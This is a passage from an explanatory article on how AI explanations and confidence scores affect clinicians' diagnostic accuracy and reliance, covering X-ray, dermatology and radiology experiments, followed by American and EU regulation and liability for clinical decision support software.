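Explanations also made the participants slightly more confident, but not more trusting. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when a participant used a model's estimate that was better than their own or ignored one that was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions without explanations and 69.2% with them, which again was not a significant difference.

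### Boxes, examples and confidence scores

The form of an explanation can still matter. In an experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, half of the explanations were boxes drawn around the suspicious part of a chest X-ray, and the other half were X-rays showing a typical case of the suggested diagnosis. Each physician read eight X-rays with advice that was correct for six and wrong for two.

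| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

With six correct suggestions for every two wrong ones, diagnoses were about five points more accurate overall with boxes than with examples, and the boxes also saved time. But with either kind of explanation, physicians got about three in four diagnoses wrong when the advice was wrong. They also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not it was correct. The study had no group without explanations. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand, so explanations from a real model might be less helpful.

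A system can also display the model's confidence, which clinicians often ask for. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested this with 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without help, then ten with a neural network's answer, ten with its probability for each answer, ten with the suspected tumour marked as well, and ten with the marked area divided into parts of high and low confidence.

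High confidence scores increased clinicians' trust in the network but led them to rely on it too much, which reduced diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made clinicians slower and less likely to agree with it. Relying more on a confident model makes sense if its confidence is well calibrated, so these scores probably overstated how often the network was right. The network was trained on a dataset of only 780 images and was 81% accurate. Confidence scores therefore need local testing, as forecasts do.

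Some of the added information also raised stress. But all participants saw the five conditions in the same order, so tiredness and practice could explain part of the change. A companion paper, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), also tested four levels of explanation with 28 clinicians and warns that explanations can have adverse effects.

### Written reasons are more persuasive

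Unlike a heat map, a written explanation can state what the model is supposed to have found. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by asking 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. The participants could read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

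Average accuracy across all the images was about the same in the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both text and a heat map. They still preferred text, and believed the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same network made the suggestions in both.

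Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct, which is different from faithfulness. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately when the diagnosis is wrong, or inaccurately when the diagnosis is right.

These ratings explain much of how participants responded. When the diagnosis was wrong, obvious errors in the explanation could help them catch the mistake, but a mostly accurate explanation misled them. They were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis when it came with accurate text than when it came with no explanation. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave reasons that the radiologists had rated highly.

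The combination of text and heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Participants may have used the heat map to check whether the text referred to the right place. But a hospital can't ensure that explanations are accurate only when the diagnosis is. The combination is useful if a model's explanations tend to be wrong when its diagnoses are, and harmful if they're still plausible in those cases.

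*Proto-Caps* describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with a model that scored features they use themselves. The explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and tended to increase errors when it was wrong. The radiologists said that the explanations matched their own criteria, which may be why the wrong ones were convincing.

### Lay people and primary care physicians

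Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with very different levels of expertise. In one experiment, 623 people with no medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A neural network's predictions were right for ten photographs and wrong for two.

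The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, all of which saw the prediction and its confidence. One group got nothing more. The others also got a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Without AI, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Help given | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
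|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain and the largest loss, as we would expect if they mainly made people more willing to follow the prediction. Lay people followed correct predictions even when dermatologists had rated the written explanation as poor. The language model rarely invented signs of disease and more often cited real criteria, such as an uneven border, that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph.

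GPT-4V wrote text to justify an answer that another network had already chosen, so its explanation could not show how that network had reached the answer. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole in terms that fitted melanoma.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each of 12 photographs, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. Their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time without AI and about 21 percentage points more often with it. Accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by nearly 26 points, and least with the written explanations, by 17.7. The confidence interval for this 8.1-point difference ran from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 in favour of the written explanations. The experiment therefore gives no sign that explanations improved accuracy, but it doesn't establish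 that they reduced it.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

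That is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who switched from their own wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice, but their score would not change. The lay people started at about 70%, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more.

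To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students and found the students more deferential than the physicians. They classed as deferential anyone who solved none of the cases the AI got wrong. People who are better at diagnosis are more likely to solve one of those cases, so they will look less deferential by this measure even if they pay the same attention to the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had lower scores before they saw the AI.

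Written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could help doctors recognize which of their diagnoses are unreliable and refer those patients to a dermatologist.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about written explanations. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses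 with a short comment on each (a differential diagnosis), or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

| Advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.)

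Only the step-by-step reasons led to a significant gain over no AI. They also beat the plain answer by 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues argue that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

The last column of the table doesn't support that, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the plain answer. The difference was clearer when a correct diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, which they accepted more often in the step-by-step format (94.0% compared with 81.2%). The detailed reasons may therefore have made good advice more convincing without making bad advice easier to reject. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format.

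Some of the gain also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which could add several points to the radiologists' scores. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's answers and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the plain answer, a difference that was not significant. That comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the cases where the formats differed, so it could easily miss a real benefit.

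The list of five diagnoses did badly, although doctors often reason with such lists themselves. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 80% of cases but at the top in only 65%. Radiologists followed the top answer too readily when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

### Why the results differ

Expertise explains part of the difference. Lay people could not tell whether a mole's border was irregular enough to matter, while radiologists could compare GPT-4's reasons with what they knew about each disease. But medical expertise is not enough. Most clinicians in the boxes-and-examples experiment were radiologists, and the participants as a group still usually followed wrong advice.

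A model's accuracy matters just as much, because persuasive explanations help when the model is usually right. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with lay people, written explanations added 4.8 points to the benefit of a correct prediction and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one. At those rates, explanations would raise average accuracy if the model was right in more than about 58% of cases. It was right in 83%, so the extra deference improved accuracy on average. But that calculation treats all errors as equal, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Following the AI when it calls a melanoma harmless does much more harm than a needless visit to a doctor.

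Whether a clinician can check an explanation also matters. Many of GPT-4's step-by-step reasons referred to facts in the case description, such as a patient having been blind in one eye for years before a tumour appeared there. A radiologist can confirm such a fact in seconds and then judge whether it supports the diagnosis. A statement that a mole looks asymmetrical is harder to check. Zewe reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

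An explanation may give clinicians facts they can check without exposing the step where the model went wrong. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists who used an AI system to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual tumours, but not the logic the system used to turn these findings into a stage. They trusted another type most because it resembled clinical reasoning, although it took more effort to read. Similarly, a doctor can confirm that a patient's lactate is high without learning whether a forecasting model gave it the right weight.

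Longer explanations take more time to read, which may itself improve decisions by making people look again. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation and about 43 with text. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times as long as its plain ones. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and text length, the step-by-step format's advantage over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its advantage over the plain answer fell to 2.5. This is hard to interpret because extra thinking time may be one of the ways an explanation helps. But reading time alone can't explain how text helps, since the list of diagnoses was even longer and did worse.

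These differences suggest that the experiments conflict less than their headline results imply. Explanations can improve average accuracy by helping people accept good advice, yet still leave them vulnerable to bad advice. None of the experiments gives strong evidence that an explanation alone reliably makes clinicians reject a wrong answer.

### Who should answer first?

Software can also ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing the model's forecast, to try to prevent overreliance. Someone who sees a suggestion first may look mainly for evidence that supports it, an effect called anchoring.

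Xu and colleagues tested this in both of their experiments. Half of the participants gave a diagnosis, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. The other half saw the suggestion with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered after the researchers hid the suggestion. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, for both lay people and physicians.

Deference seemed to increase when the AI's answer came first. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. The largest rise among physicians, 19 points, occurred with written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this rise as a weakness in physicians' ability to resist errors. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a 19-point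 rise is three or four people.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, mainly studied when physicians should consult an AI system. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to complete as many of six written cases as they could. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 with special instructions from the start. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, and then pasted their answers into the system for a second opinion. In both groups, the system could produce a table that compared the physician's ideas with its own and criticised each.

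| How the physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the AI groups could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Asking physicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI therefore didn't improve their decisions and may have made them worse, perhaps because people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down.

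The gain over ordinary resources is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers. Those physicians then had a second look at each case as well as the AI's help. The trial also didn't include deliberately wrong advice, and GPT-4 was good at these cases, which favours whichever method leads physicians to adopt more of its answers. Even so, the second opinion lowered the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 of the 146 cases, while raising it in 52.

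The trial also found that GPT-4 anchored on the physician's answers, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore them when forming its own. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them, compared with 3% where it had not. A second opinion that repeats the first can make a physician more confident without adding evidence. Software can avoid this by generating the model's answer before the model receives the physician's, and hiding that answer until the physician has finished.

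A forecasting model's output can reflect the doctor's own opinion when its inputs include orders and treatments, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. Its agreement with the doctor can therefore also be less reassuring than it seems.

Asking clinicians for their own judgment before showing them a forecast can make them less likely to act on it. The MARS-ED physicians, who saw the forecast only after drawing up a plan, almost never changed their plans. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Asking first can also make an urgent warning useless if the software withholds it until a busy nurse has entered an estimate.

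Asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the forecast is therefore most justified when they have time to think, the model makes serious mistakes, and they have a real chance of recognising those mistakes. A doctor considering whether to withhold a treatment could write down an estimated risk before opening the forecast. Xu and colleagues propose that the software should then give a short reason if the doctor and the model agree. If they disagree, it should give more detailed evidence, including anything that counts against the model's answer.

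## What does the law require a clinician to be shown?

Neither American federal law nor EU law requires hospitals to show clinicians a SHAP chart, a heat map or any other specific kind of explanation. In the United States, a developer can keep some software outside medical device regulation by giving clinicians enough information to judge its recommendations for themselves. A separate American rule requires developers of certified health record software to disclose facts about their predictive tools, but it ends in late December 2026. EU law imposes broader duties, but most have not taken effect yet.

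### The American test

In 2016 Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device to leave out some decision support software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the change in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January 2026. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

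1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a monitoring device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
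4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion rules out every ECG network described earlier, however well its developers explain it, because the FDA counts an ECG waveform as a pattern. It also rules out Mirai and Sybil because they analyse images. A cardiologist's written note that an ECG shows atrial fibrillation counts as medical information, so software can use the note without becoming a device.

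The FDA similarly distinguishes a single measurement from many. It treats one blood glucose result as information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, though it accepts that there is a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for deterioration is a device, even if the readings come from the patient's ordinary record.

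The FDA notes that it has regulated software for images and signals for many years. There is also a practical case for treating such software differently, since a doctor can assess a potassium level or a diagnosis, but nobody can check a forecast by reading the 60,000 voltages behind it.

The third criterion fits forecasts poorly, because the FDA has long interpreted "recommendations" to mean a set of options, and a forecast is a single output. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to require developers to list several options even when only one made clinical sense. The agency has kept that interpretation, but since January 2026 it has not intended to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. The agency's examples of software covered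 by this policy include some risk forecasts.

| FDA's example | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| The same software, forecasting an event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning and discussion with the patient | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
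| Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Device |
| An alarm for sepsis or stroke, based on the patient's medical information | Device |

The two forecasts of death differ in their time horizon, their data and how staff will use them. A transplant team has days or weeks to consider a one-year risk, compare it with published evidence and talk to the patient, while a nurse who gets an escalation alert may have only minutes.

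A forecast with some features of each is harder to classify. RISKINDEX, the model in the Dutch MARS-ED trial, forecasts death within 31 days from routine blood tests, but physicians see the result while deciding what to do with an emergency patient. An American developer of such a tool could not be sure how to classify it because, as Covington points out, the FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

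### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- **Purpose:** what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** which data it needs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they have to be.
- **Development and testing:** a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the validation results. A clinician should be able to tell whether the data represent their own patients, and for which groups performance is untested or highly variable.
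- **This patient:** the relevant facts about the patient, and anything that limits the recommendation, such as a missing or unexpected value.

The agency does not prescribe any explanation technique, and it lets developers use other approaches that achieve the same purpose. It doesn't ask them to publish a model's weights or use an interpretable model. Its recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether its method is secret. The agency also recommends putting the details most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader.

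A good track record alone is not enough, though. In another FDA example, software uses a woman's latest mammogram report and other medical records to suggest follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, summarised its performance and described its purpose clearly. The FDA still considers it a device because the developers did not adequately disclose the inputs, gave too little detail to show whether the results would apply elsewhere, and told clinicians nothing about the key variables behind each recommendation.

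A developer might try to use a SHAP chart to show clinicians those key variables. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information, but it sets no test of whether the chart matches what the model computed. A misleading chart could therefore seem to meet the recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter what its developers disclose, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency also argues that urgency increases automation bias, since people under pressure cannot properly consider other information. That is reasonable, but in the experiments described earlier, clinicians also followed wrong advice when no patient was waiting. The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do, so the developer does not have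 to show that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

Software that fails the test is a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. It is still legal, and its developer does not automatically have to give clinicians an explanation. The four recommendations above are for software whose developer claims the exemption. Even then they are not binding, because FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not create enforceable duties.

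The FDA lists AI among the methods a developer might summarise for clinicians, so Covington goes slightly too far in describing the guidance as silent on AI. However, the agency does not explain how a neural network could pass the fourth criterion. Epic's Curiosity would be a good test, because it uses no images or waveforms but its count of simulated futures does not identify the patient's key variables. The FDA may say more about models of this kind, since it published a discussion paper on the risks and promise of generative AI in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

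### The end of the 31 disclosures

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), used to fill part of this gap. ONC certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In the proposal for its latest rule, ONC (2025) cited a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals had a certified record system.

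Since January 2025, an ONC rule called HTI-1 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these facts cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in validation and how the developer will monitor it. People often call this list a model card or a nutrition label. It describes the tool in general and does not include the reasons a particular patient got a high score. The rule also required developers to manage the risks of these tools.

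ONC's new rule, HTI-5, released on 26 October 2026, removes both duties. The agency had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14. It kept the privacy and security requirements but still removed the model card. The GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027. ONC's proposal scheduled the decision support change for the main effective date, and Nonalgorithmic also reports 28 December.

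ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government estimates that the rule as a whole will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but this figure does not show what the model cards cost.

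According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the model card opposed removing it. Some commenters said its main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. The American Hospital Association supported much of the proposal but also opposed removing the card, according to TechTarget.

The California Department of Justice (2026) made the most detailed objection. It had asked hospitals in the state how they checked commercial algorithms for racial bias. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because vendors treated the details as trade secrets. The department argued that if clinicians found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry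 and hospital group, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency important.

Neither side has good evidence on whether the cards helped. In its proposal, ONC said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at any of the 31 facts. But the requirement was less than a year old then, and nobody seems to have studied who was reading the cards. The survey is weak evidence too, because people who join a coalition on health AI are likely to value transparency, and they may value it without using model cards. The objection about who reads the cards is stronger. If a vendor defines sepsis differently from the hospital, as Epic did for its first model, the hospital's buyers can act on that fact before any patient is affected, but a nurse responding to an alert cannot.

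ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety also does not cover software outside the device definition, which the FDA does not review. Nonalgorithmic notes that this includes many of the tools inside electronic records. Developers who want to stay outside the definition still have a reason to disclose their data and validation results, since the fourth criterion depends on them, but no agency checks those disclosures in advance.

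The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act remains. It forbids hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through decision support tools, but it does not bind the companies that sell them software. Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the HTI-1 disclosures as information that could help with this duty. After 28 December, hospitals will still have the duty but no guaranteed source for the information.

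The required search for risky tools can also miss some. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black patients without using race, so a search for tools with race among their inputs would not find it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to a hospital using such a tool.

Hospitals will now have to get this information through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 facts into purchase agreements, and to require them again with every update of the model. A hospital should make sure the agreement covers at least:

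- the outcome the model forecasts, exactly how the developer defined it, and the horizon
- the patients and years the training data came from
- validation results, including results for subgroups and for hospitals like its own
- the inputs, including any that measure race, sex, age or disability
- notice of changes to the model, and the right to test it locally and publish the results.

The first and last of these go somewhat beyond what Nonalgorithmic recommends, but the history of the sepsis model is a good argument for both. Large hospital groups can probably negotiate such terms, but small rural hospitals have much less bargaining power and are less likely to have staff who can test a model.

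### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which will include most software that forecasts disease or death to guide care. EU device law usually requires an outside body to approve software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and the AI Act treats AI that needs this approval as high-risk. The Act also separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients.

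Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and include information that helps explain its output. These requirements overlap heavily with the FDA's recommendations and ONC's 31 facts, but in the EU they will be binding. The Act does not name an explanation technique either.

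Developers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or override the output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. There is little evidence that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it.

The Act also gives patients, but not clinicians, a right to an explanation. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an AI system with one of the listed high-risk uses, and the decision significantly affects a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The organisation must then explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This could cover a patient whom software had placed low in an emergency queue, but generally not one whose doctor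 used a cancer forecast from a system that was high-risk only because it was a medical device.

None of these duties applies to hospital forecasts yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. Existing device law continues to apply.

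The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them, with limited exceptions, which are narrower for health data. A person subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. A doctor who considers a forecast along with everything else about the patient is not making a solely automated decision. But in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to a clinic that refused appointments to everyone whose score fell below a cut-off, with a doctor merely signing the list.

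In a 2025 case about another credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that the company must explain to the person, in terms they can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula does not satisfy this right to information. The court suggested that a counterfactual statement, saying how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. Such a statement suits someone who wants to challenge a refusal of credit, but a patient could mistake it for medical advice.

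### Who is liable?

Courts have decided very few cases about clinicians who followed or overrode a machine-learning model, so most of what is known about their liability comes from general negligence law and experiments with mock jurors. In the United States, a doctor is usually liable for an injury if the care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor would have provided and this caused the harm. A forecast does not change that test, so following the software does not excuse bad care, and overriding an alert is not negligent if a competent doctor would have done the same.

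Malpractice law gives doctors a reason to follow a model only when it agrees with usual practice. If a doctor follows an unusual recommendation and the patient is harmed, the doctor has departed from the standard of care and has only the model's recommendation as a defense. But the standard could change. If most hospitals came to use a deterioration forecast that reliably saved lives, ignoring it without a good reason might become negligent.

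Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as mock jurors and judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Mock jurors seem less hostile to following AI than lawyers might expect.

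Clinicians look worse in hindsight if they overrode a correct warning. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI if they were also told how often its alarms were false.

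That last result matters for forecasts of rare events, because a doctor who does nothing further after a flag will usually be right. But only the patients who are harmed sue, and the record will show that the software flagged them. A hospital that has measured the positive predictive value among its own patients can show how often such flags are correct. It also helps if the doctor wrote down at the time why they disagreed with the flag. Both experiments used short written scenarios rather than real trials, where jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often doctors would lose in court.

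Developers can be liable as well. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for an injured person to prove and the person shows that a defect is likely. An opaque model could therefore be harder for its developer to defend. The directive does not protect the clinician, whose own conduct still falls under each country's negligence law.
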